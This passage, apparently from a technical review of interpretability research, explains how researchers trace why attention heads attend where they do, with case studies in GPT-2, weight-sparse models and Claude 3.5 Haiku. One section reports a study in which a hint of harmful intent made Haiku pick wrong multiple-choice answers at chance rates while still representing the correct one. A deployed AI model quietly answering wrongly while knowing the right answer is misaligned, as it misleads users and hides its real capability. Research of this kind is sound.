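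Position is the hardest part to label. In GPT-2, a position embedding enters the residual stream and can have its own term in the attention score, or an SAE can mix it into features that also carry meaning. A commenter on Wynroe and Sharkey's work proposes measuring how much of each feature's activity can be predicted from position alone, and hopes the results will be near 0% or 100%. With rotary embeddings, no feature represents distance. Kamath and colleagues left this case for future work, although they expect it to matter for induction. If a text mentions two people called "Aunt", an induction head should usually attend to the more recent name, even though the features at the two names may be nearly the same.

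## Finding which heads carry a connection between features

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, and even a short prompt can produce tens of thousands of scores, so a researcher first has to know which heads mattered. If a "Sally" feature drives the "Sally" logit, for example, the scores worth explaining are those of the heads that carried this influence. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues don't identify these heads, because each edge sums the influence along every route between its two features.

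### Counting the routes

Suppose two transcoder features have five attention layers between them, with 16 heads in each layer. At each layer, the earlier feature's influence on the later one can go through one of the 16 heads or stay in the residual stream. These 17 options per layer give 17⁵ = 1,419,857 possible paths.

Each sequence of heads can also take many paths through the text, because a head can move information from any position to any later one or leave it where it is. If the two features are ten tokens apart, a sequence of five heads can connect them in 1,001 ways. Counting these separately gives about 1.1 billion paths. Most of them presumably contribute almost nothing, but finding the few that matter is a search problem, which Kamath and colleagues left for future work. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

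It is possible to measure one head's share of an edge without listing the routes. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a December 2025 study now titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They calculate the edge with and without the routes that pass through the head, and take the difference:

share(h) = edge(s → t) − edge(s → t, with h blocked)

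For the 80 heads in the example, this takes 80 extra calculations instead of 1.4 million. But a route through two heads counts towards both heads' shares. If one route runs through heads A and B and contributes 4, and another runs through head C and contributes 2, the edge is 6 but the shares are 4, 4 and 2, which add up to 10. The shares also don't show that A passed information to B, or at which token. Without that token, we don't know which of A's and B's attention scores to explain.

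### Placing features at every layer

Kamath and colleagues avoid long routes by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so an edge between two different positions has at most 16 routes, each through a single head. A longer route appears in the graph as a chain of edges, and the features along the chain show what information was present at each step.

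They experimented with three ways of doing this:

| Method | What the new features describe | Reconstruction errors | Steps through MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-token transcoders** | what mixtures of heads move between tokens | build up across layers | linear |
| **SAEs on attention outputs** | the combined output of each attention layer | build up across layers | linear |
| **SAEs on the residual stream** | the whole stream at each layer | new reconstruction at each layer | not linear |

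The first two methods add attention features to a graph that already has transcoder features for the MLP layers. Both leave the errors of all earlier layers in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes dominated the resulting attributions, so they chose the third method, which decomposes the stream again at each layer.

The drawback is that MLP layers are nonlinear again. Without transcoders to replace them, the graph has to use a gradient, which is accurate only near the model's current state. Suppose a neuron subtracts 3 from its input and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If two features each add 2 to the input, the neuron outputs 1. The gradient gives each feature an attribution of 2, but removing either one lowers the output by only 1. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only to the given prompt.

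These graphs also need more nodes. If information stays in the residual stream for five layers, the graph needs a feature for it at each layer, whereas a transcoder graph can connect its source to its eventual use with one edge.

### The head-loading formula

In a graph of residual-stream features, an edge between adjacent layers has up to three parts: what attention heads carried, what the MLP layer carried, and what simply stayed in the stream. Take a source feature s at position k and a target feature t at position q. The part carried by attention is

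Σ_h a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) · A_h(q, k)

The term for head h is its head loading on this edge. Kamath and colleagues store the terms separately instead of keeping only their sum.

The source's activation, a_s, measures how much of the feature there was to copy. The attention weight, A_h(q, k), sets how much the head copied from that position on this prompt. The factor in brackets depends only on the head's OV circuit and the two features' directions, and measures how far the head turns the source's direction into the target's. If this factor is negative, the head suppresses the target. The target's activation, a_t, gives more weight to edges that lead to strongly active features.

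The formula here represents the target feature by v_t, the direction that the SAE uses to rebuild the stream, whereas a transcoder graph uses the direction that the target feature reads. Kamath and colleagues ignore the SAE's reading directions, which they regard as only a tool for working out which features are active.

Suppose a_s is 4 and a_t is 2, and three heads connect the features:

| | v_tᵀ W_OV v_s | Attention weight | Head loading |
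|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| **Head 2** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| **Head 3** | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Head 1 carries 79% of the total, so its attention score is the one to split into feature pairs. Head 2 attends to the source as strongly as head 1 but copies little of this feature, while head 3 would copy the feature well but hardly attends to the source. Neither the attention pattern alone nor the weights alone would therefore have been enough to identify head 1.

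The head loading formula covers only what a head writes directly into the residual stream. In a transformer whose MLP layers come after the attention layers, it leaves out information that goes through a head and then through the next MLP layer.

Head loadings also don't predict which heads would carry the influence if the model were disturbed. Kamath and colleagues changed features inside the QK circuits of heads with high loadings on the Aunt Sally prompt, and had to include roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

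### Training a model to attend to fewer tokens

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) say in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that head loadings are too dense to give simple attention circuits in most cases. They attribute this to superposition across heads, which nobody has confirmed in a language model, but the density itself is well supported. One connection in ordinary GPT-2 ran through more than forty heads, so even exact loadings would leave a researcher with that many scores to explain.

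Draye and colleagues responded by changing the model. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate opens with a probability that rises with the attention score, and the head's softmax weight counts only if the gate is open:

weight(q, k) = G(q, k) · A(q, k)

G is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so penalising them directly would leave many tiny connections that could each still carry information. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the first gate is open, they become 0.67, 0 and 0.

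The gated weights no longer have to add up to one, so a head doesn't have to attend to a sink when it moves no information. This probably explains a side effect that Draye and colleagues report. In ordinary GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers, but in the sparse version it is close to zero from layer 5 onward.

They continue training an already trained model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss at or below a target. The penalty on open gates increases while the loss is below the target and decreases while it is above. They trained all the weights of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they used passages of 512 tokens and a less demanding method that learns a limited adjustment to the weights. Training each model took one or two weeks on a single GPU.

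| | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| **OLMo-7B** | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The abstract describes this as retaining the original loss, which is nearly true. The increases in loss mean that, on a geometric average, the models give the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability than before. The sparse OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B matched the ordinary version at retrieving facts from passages of 8,192 tokens.

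For the attribution graphs, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, since training one for OLMo would have cost too much. They compared ten pruned graphs and measured how much of each edge depended on each head, and on each pair of key and query positions within a head. These measurements gave the averages mentioned earlier, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer position pairs to account for 90% of an edge. Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero and needs no measurement, the time per graph also fell from several hours to several minutes.

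On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph connects a group of features for "large" directly to the output "small". In the sparse model, five heads in the late layers account for 80% of this connection. All five read from the word "large" and write to the last token, so none depends on another to pass the information along. The same connection takes more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2.

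With only five heads to explain, Draye and colleagues could trace which features shaped their key and query vectors. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly shaped the keys, and features for text inside quotation marks mainly shaped the queries. The heads' OV circuits then turned "large" into "small". This fully accounts for one connection, explaining both what the heads copied and why they attended where they did, but it comes from a single prompt in a small model.

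Sparse attention alone would have shown much less. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention weights apply to a model's internal vectors, not to the words at those positions. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between these vectors and the words, whether or not attention was sparse. So attention weights can show that a head read from the position of "large", but the transcoder features are needed to show what information it read there.

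### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train models from scratch with sparse weights, rather than making the attention pattern sparse. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron, and each channel (a single dimension of a query, key or value vector), then connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes a head's QK circuit small enough to read directly, without a trained dictionary of features.

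The models predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, Gao and colleagues pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. The researchers then spent about a day interpreting by hand each of three circuits that looked simple, all of which depend on attention.

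The circuit that closes a string uses one head, with one channel for matching and one for copying. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other whether it is single or double. The head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so the head attends to the quotation mark whatever the current token is. The two signals and two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

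A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal for opening brackets to estimate how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses this estimate as its query. Its attention score exceeds that of the head's sink only for nested lists, so the softmax acts as a threshold and the head writes "close two brackets" only for those lists. The nesting signal affects the answer only by changing where the second head attends, so an attribution graph with frozen attention would show no edge from this signal to the answer.

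The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that specifies its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with the copied name and retrieves the type. This resembles the two-head induction mechanism, except that the later head retrieves a type instead of the next word.

Gao and colleagues are less sure of the second and third circuits than of the first, and those two are also more entangled with the rest of the model. The bracket circuit's six channels alone have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task. So sparse weights make some attention circuits easy to read, but not attention in general.

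Pruning can also remove the attention pattern that a circuit should explain. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and pruned them for the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key channels, so the same head attended to every token equally. The circuit still gave the right answer because the value channels it kept were active almost only on names. Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense version of the task, with "is" and "when" as the right answers. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training. Drori also set pruned parts to zero instead of their average values, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

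The bracket circuit also contains a head that attends to everything equally, so the same doubt applies to it, but Gao and colleagues tested that circuit on the full model. If the head averages over all earlier tokens, a long list should weaken the signal. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. This result is better evidence for the circuit than its small size is.

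Later work on these models has focused on the MLP layers. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled weights, used a language model to describe when each one matters, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The sample included no attention weights. The public viewer that Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* also covers only MLP layers.

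### Do the findings carry over to ordinary models?

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the strongest models. The circuits found in weight-sparse models are therefore useful mainly if ordinary models work in similar ways.

The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that they estimate nesting in a related way, though it doesn't show that they use the same two heads.

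Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. But training had pushed the two models to be interchangeable at these points, so we should expect some agreement. The head in the string circuit copies this same signal, so the experiment tests the OV side of the explanation but gives little evidence about why the ordinary model attends to the quotation mark.

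Draye and colleagues compared their two versions of GPT-2. On two tasks, the versions shared 40–50% of their most important heads. This could be close to chance, depending on how many heads were compared, because two random sets of 60 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 42%. For individual connections between tokens, the overlap was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They did not intend the sparse model to preserve the original circuits, and they conclude that it has partly reorganised its computation and is not a pruned copy of the original.

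An attention circuit from a sparse model is thus a hypothesis about the ordinary model, and researchers have to test it there. However, sparse attention reduces performance so little that people could use the sparse model in place of the original, and the explanation would then apply to the model in use. So far, Draye and colleagues have built such feature-level explanations only for GPT-2.

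## What feature pairs revealed about attention in Claude models

Kamath and colleagues tried QK attribution and head loadings on a few prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several prompts came from earlier work, where frozen graphs had shown what information the model copied but not why it attended to that information. The researchers chose the prompts themselves and call the results first attempts, so the case studies show what the method can find but don't measure how often it succeeds.

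The researchers tested their explanations mainly by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs and watching how the output changes. In the key experiments, they changed the feature only where a head computes its attention scores. The head's OV circuit still read the original vector, so any effect had to come from a change in where the head attended.

### Two steps in the Aunt Sally prompt

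In the simplest form of induction, one attention head adds information about the preceding token to a token's representation, and a later head uses that information to locate the token. Kamath and colleagues traced both steps in Haiku.

Many edges lead from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning "the last token was 'Aunt'". The same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, "title preceding a name" features, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". In these pairs, a name attends to its title, whereas a textbook previous-token head attends one step back whatever the words are. However, the analysis left out positional information, so it doesn't show how much of the score depends on the two words being adjacent.

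At the second "Aunt", another small set of heads copies "Sally" forward. Feature pairs suggest that these heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The match is therefore looser than in the toy models, where the current token has to be identical to the token before the key.

To test this, the researchers picked heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features in their keys at "Sally". Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. A graph with frozen attention patterns would have implied no change, because the heads could still copy the same information. The experiment shows the role of the first "Aunt", which is missing from such a graph. That token helps mark "Sally" as an aunt's name, which raises a later attention score.

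On the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, the same heads use two independent matches, one for "Mary" and one for names of aunts or uncles. The matches add to the attention score, so their effects on the attention weights multiply. If each match adds 2 points, a position with one match gets about 7 times as much attention as an otherwise equal position with none, and a position with both gets about 55 times as much. The heads can therefore attend much more to a name that matches both ways without a feature for the combination. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which makes the heads attend more to names by default.

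The weak cross terms showed that this QK circuit has a rank of at least 2, but the rank could be much higher. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method for estimating the rank of a single match. The method compares how queries and keys vary together when a feature is present in both and when it isn't, with everything else held constant. The rank of the difference is the number of dimensions that the match uses. On an artificial task with known features, the method recovered the correct ranks.

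### When other heads take over

Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to steer fewer than half as many, apparently because later heads otherwise compensate. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect. Because of it, a head may have carried the information on the original run even if steering that head alone leaves the output unchanged.

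*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like a backup can also come from heads that already oppose the answer in the undisturbed model, in proportion to how strongly other components support it. Suppose one head adds 6 to the answer's logit and a later head responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 4, even though no other head has started to help. On the name-completion task from "Interpretability in the Wild", all seven heads that followed the paper's rule opposed the answer in this way.

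The freezing experiment on Haiku shows that much of the compensation depends on changes in attention patterns, but it doesn't distinguish between helpful heads starting to attend and opposing heads ceasing to. Earlier work had also traced some self-repair to normalisation and MLP neurons, and freezing attention patterns would not remove those effects. Kamath and colleagues described the result in a footnote and left a closer study for later.

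### Opposites in French

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers who built it guessed that special attention heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. But they couldn't confirm this or explain what would activate such heads here, when most sentences containing "petit" don't call for its opposite.

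Head loadings traced the small-to-large edges to a limited set of heads. The features contributing to these heads' attention scores included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "faible" (weak) and "peu" (little). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

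The model's wrong answers were still words related to "small", so it had retained the word and lost only the reversal. In this prompt, then, attention selects a source of information, and the query also controls whether the model applies an operation that these heads' OV circuits perform.

### Choosing the right option

To answer the World War II question, Haiku has to attend to option B rather than the other two. Kamath and colleagues traced this to a fairly small set of heads whose keys depend on "correct answer" features, which are active on the right option. Luger and colleagues describe the matching query-side feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so these heads are always biased towards correct answers, and more strongly when a question calls for one.

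The researchers then lowered the "correct answer" features on option B and, in separate runs, raised them on A or C. The model's answers supported the mechanism. The steering covered every token from one option's content to the start of the next option's content, including the next option's letter, so these runs don't show which of those tokens matters.

The explanation also covers only how Haiku finds the option it has marked as correct, not how it came to mark 1945. "Correct answer" seems to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hid most of the connections between those tokens, and the researchers could not work out how the model combined the features.

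In November 2025, Goel and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same kind of head on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was right. But the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong option.

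Feature pairs suggested why. A query-side feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with key-side features for harmful content, and this lowered the attention scores. This pair's effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with "correct answer" itself. When Goel and colleagues steered the refusal feature down, accuracy rose to 93%, even when they changed only the queries of some middle-layer heads.

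This evidence is broader than a single prompt can give, but the account has gaps. Lowering the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, although raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. Parts of the residual stream that the trained features don't capture also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, objects that a model can't always mark an option as correct while reading it. If the options come before the question, nothing the model computes at an option's tokens can depend on the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model, answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. In three combinations of Llama model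 and question type, the heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly the same in both orders.

The objection shows that "correct answer" features can't be the full explanation, but it doesn't contradict the finding on Haiku, where the prompt put the question first. According to the post, two mechanisms could share the same heads. A head could match "correct answer" features when they are available and match the content of the question with the content of the options when they aren't. Feature pairs would distinguish these two cases even though the heads are the same.

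### Checking a statement without working out the answer

In the most surprising case study, Haiku answers a yes-or-no question about the color of a banana. It says "Yes" when asked whether the color is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question. A graph of this process would show "color" and "banana" features producing a "yellow" feature, which the model would then match against the color in the question.

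They found no clear evidence of this. Tracing back from "Yes" led to "correct answer" features and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to features for false statements about equalities and then to a feature for discordant statements. Both the "plausible" and the "discordant" feature received strong input from the "banana" token, through fairly generic noun features and some features for "banana". These inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set should signal a plausible statement and the other a false one.

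The real difference lay in which heads carried the information. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried it in the yellow prompt, and a separate group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. In both groups, the color at the query position interacts with "banana" at the key position:

| | "Banana" with "yellow" | "Banana" with "red" |
|---|---|---|
| **Concordance heads** | raises the score | lowers the score |
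| **Discordance heads** | lowers the score | raises the score |

The comparison therefore takes place inside the attention scores. When the color suits the object, a concordance head attends to "banana" and its OV circuit converts the information there into the "plausible" feature. When the color clashes, a discordance head attends to the same word and writes the "discordant" feature. The model can reject a red banana this way without producing the answer "yellow". A frozen graph contains only the copying step, so it shows "banana" leading to "Yes" in one prompt and to "No" in the other.

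To test this account, the researchers took the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of the concordance and discordance heads, raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Moderate steering was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". In further experiments, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect.

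Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clash is enough to reject it. A person, for example, can reject 1,023,331 as the answer to 24 × 4 from its size alone. The explanation fits the asymmetry, but Kamath and colleagues haven't shown that the heads divide the work this way.

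The same heads respond to arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. The concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads do so when it is wrong. The important query-side feature is for numbers separated by an interval of 5. It interacts with the "5" or the "6" on the key side, with the same pattern of signs as in the banana example.

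Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23. But this result departs less from what they expected than the banana case did. The model still derives something from 18 and 23, namely that they are 5 apart, and compares it with the number in the question. It seems to skip the particular calculation that a person would expect. The model may instead compute the sum in a part of the network that the features don't capture, in which case the graph would not show it.

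The eigenvalues of W_QK provide evidence that does not depend on features. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a direction it otherwise leaves unchanged. A positive eigenvalue raises the attention score of a query and a key that share that direction, and a negative one lowers it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This suggests that the heads favor matches or mismatches in general, but the researchers have not yet established which kinds of property the heads can check or exactly what their OV circuits read.

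Researchers had already found similar heads in open models with a different method. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes "consistency heads" in four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a calculation's result match, or fail to match, the final answer given later in the text. Changing the activations of a few of them made all four models better at spotting an error that appears in both places, which a check for agreement alone would miss because the two wrong numbers match. This supports the idea that models use different machinery to check statements than to compute answers, and that the check can be shallow.

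### Labels taken from a single prompt

Kamath and colleagues name heads after what they do on the prompt being studied, and they don't expect that to be a head's only role. Later work on the answer-selection head and on a line-width head confirmed that this caution was needed. An August 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations describes a graph of one prompt as an "execution trace" rather than a general algorithm. Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. When the review was published, nobody had reproduced the attention method on an open model. Neuronpedia has since added a version of QK tracing for Qwen3-1.7B.

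Labels for features can also mislead. In May 2026, another group at Anthropic described two features that were both active when a model was asked for the color of grass. Both features activated on text about green and promoted words about green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the numerical codes for colors in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

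A pair of features can therefore be correctly credited with contributing to an attention score and still be mislabeled. Steering helps avoid crediting a feature that has no effect, but it gives much weaker evidence that a label such as "name of aunt or uncle" is accurate. The researchers based these labels on examples of text that activates each feature.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

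Turning feature pairs into a general rule can take a lot of further work, as a study of line breaks shows. Many documents have lines of a fixed width, and a model continuing such a document has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to estimate the length of the current line and the usual line width, then judge whether the next word will fit.

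The researchers first tried probing and patching without features and made little progress. QK attributions on one prompt then gave them a starting point. The strongest key feature represented a previous line of 40–60 characters, and the strongest query feature represented a current line that had reached 35–50 characters. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that each covered part of a continuous scale.

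To find that scale, they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations at each character count. The averages lay along a twisting curve, almost entirely within six dimensions. They also trained a linear detector for each count and each line width. In the residual stream, the count detectors overlapped only weakly with the width detectors, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25.

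One attention head's query and key weights rotate the curves for character count and line width so that a count aligns with a slightly larger width, at a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

What the researchers call a boundary head can't measure the space left on a line by itself. One such head produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads in a layer, each of which rotates the curves by a different amount. The heads' responses peak at different distances from the end of the line, and their sum distinguishes all of the distances that matter. Later features combine this estimate with the length of the planned next word.

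When Gurnee and colleagues removed the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line, the model's predictions got much worse only where a newline came next. They could also make the model more or less likely to break the line before "aluminum" by replacing the values in those dimensions with the averages for a different amount of space.

Each feature pair was accurate but described only one stretch of a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on explanations made of features. They could avoid it here because they knew which number to look for, and they expect avoiding it to be much harder for concepts that don't lie on an obvious scale.

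They also used their account to predict a failure on new text, which is a harder test than steering a feature that researchers have already found. On a wider range of text, some heads that normally help count characters from the previous newline attended instead to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary sentence without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away.

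It is less clear how widely models use this mechanism. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves and rotations in four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They tested Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 2 models, found the rotation 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B, and concluded that it depends on the model's architecture.

### Matching rhymes

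Luger and colleagues used feature pairs to explain an attention head that had puzzled them in HeadVis. In a poem, the head attended strongly from "gleam" to the newline after an earlier "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The leading query-side feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key-side feature was for a newline after an "ee" sound.

This is induction with a looser match. An ordinary induction head would attend to the token after an earlier "gleam", whereas this one attends to the token after a word that rhymes with "gleam". The looser matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. The OV circuit reads a newline and promotes a newline, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

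The evidence for the rhyme match comes from attribution on one example, with no steering experiment like those on the Aunt Sally prompt. But Luger and colleagues found that other induction heads in the middle layers also often make abstract matches, while those in early layers tend to match exact tokens. Some middle-layer heads match words across languages or match a word with its opposite. Others match the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

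## Replacing attention layers with learned sparse components

QK attribution breaks down the attention scores of a model's own heads, but a head can do several unrelated jobs and share each of them with other heads. Some researchers have therefore trained substitutes for whole attention layers. Like transcoders, these substitutes are meant to imitate a layer using many small parts that are easier to understand than the originals, with only a few active at a time.

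Researchers have tried five main designs, one of which replaces only the attention pattern:

| Design | Input | What it learns | Output | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention-output SAE** | what the layer wrote at one token | features of that output | the same vector, rebuilt | already applied |
| **Multi-token transcoder** | residual stream at every token | features, with a mixture of heads for each | the layer's output | borrowed from the model |
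| **Attention replacement layer** | residual stream at every token | many simple heads | the layer's output | learned |
| **QK diagonalisation** | a head's queries and keys | matched query and key features | the attention pattern | learned |
| **Lorsa** | residual stream at every token | thousands of heads that each write one direction | the layer's output | learned |

Attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders use attention patterns that the model has already computed, so they can't explain those patterns. The other three compute their own.

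### Attention-output SAEs

An attention-output SAE rebuilds the vector that an attention layer adds to the residual stream at one token. Kissane and colleagues trained such SAEs in 2024 and used them to find the "and" signal in GPT-2 small. Because the layer's output is a sum over heads and earlier tokens, so is the input to each feature:

input to feature i at q = Σ_h Σ_k A_h(q, k) r_iᵀ W_OV^h x_k + constant

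Here r_i is the direction that the feature reads. Each term measures how much one head, attending to one earlier token, contributed to the feature. The attention weights enter the sum as givens, so the result still describes what the heads copied.

Jermyn and colleagues added these features to attribution graphs that already had cross-layer transcoders. This placed each step of attention at a particular layer and token. They found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected. Many of the new features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

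The features also have no fixed link to particular heads. A feature may get its input from a single head in one prompt and from several others in the next. Each feature is active only at the token where the information arrives, so its activations alone don't show where the information came from. The main advantage is that training is convenient, since it needs the activations of only one token at a time.

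### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder follows a feature from the token where it starts to the token where it ends up. An encoder first computes the feature's activation at each source token, f_i(k). The transcoder then moves these activations with a pattern that is specific to the feature:

P_i(q, k) = Σ_h c_ih A_h(q, k) + c_i0 I(q, k)

output(q) = Σ_i Σ_k P_i(q, k) f_i(k) d_i

A_h is the real attention pattern of head h, and I is an extra pattern in which each token attends only to itself. Training sets the mixing weights c and the direction d_i that the feature writes. The mixing weights are the same for every prompt, so each feature has a fixed assignment to heads, unlike the features in attention-output SAEs.

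A mixing weight can be negative. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 on the token itself and −1 on a head that attends to the previous token. If its activations on four tokens are 0, 3, 3 and 0, its outputs are 0, 3, 0 and −3. The 3 marks where the active stretch begins, and the −3 marks the first token after it ends. Jermyn and colleagues found many features of this kind. They don't know what these features are for, but suggest that the features may work like edge detectors in image models.

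Transcoders with 100,000 features were trained on an 18-layer transformer. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where a repeating pattern in code breaks. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, writing a positive value up to the reversal and a negative value afterwards. Features with similar mixing weights often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters or performing induction in code.

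Jermyn and colleagues also used these transcoders to ask whether where a model attends is linked to what it copies. If the two were independent, it would be simpler to train an ordinary SAE and then work out which heads move its features. They tried two versions of this simpler approach:

- In one, they took SAE features and moved each of them through whichever single head moved it most on the given text. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, but not hugely so.
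- In the other, the features came from SAE training alone, and a separate step learned how a single head should move each of them. These features were much harder to interpret. They also reconstructed the layer no better than single-head transcoders did, except when very few features were active.

They concluded that attending and copying are probably linked, which favours components that do both. Much of this evidence comes from inspecting features by eye, and the first comparison limited the SAE features to one head at a time.

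Jermyn and colleagues accept that this method leaves the attention patterns unexplained, because they could interpret many features from text examples and the resulting patterns. But they point out that for multiple-choice questions, all of the interesting logic is in the choice of where to attend.

### Attention replacement layers

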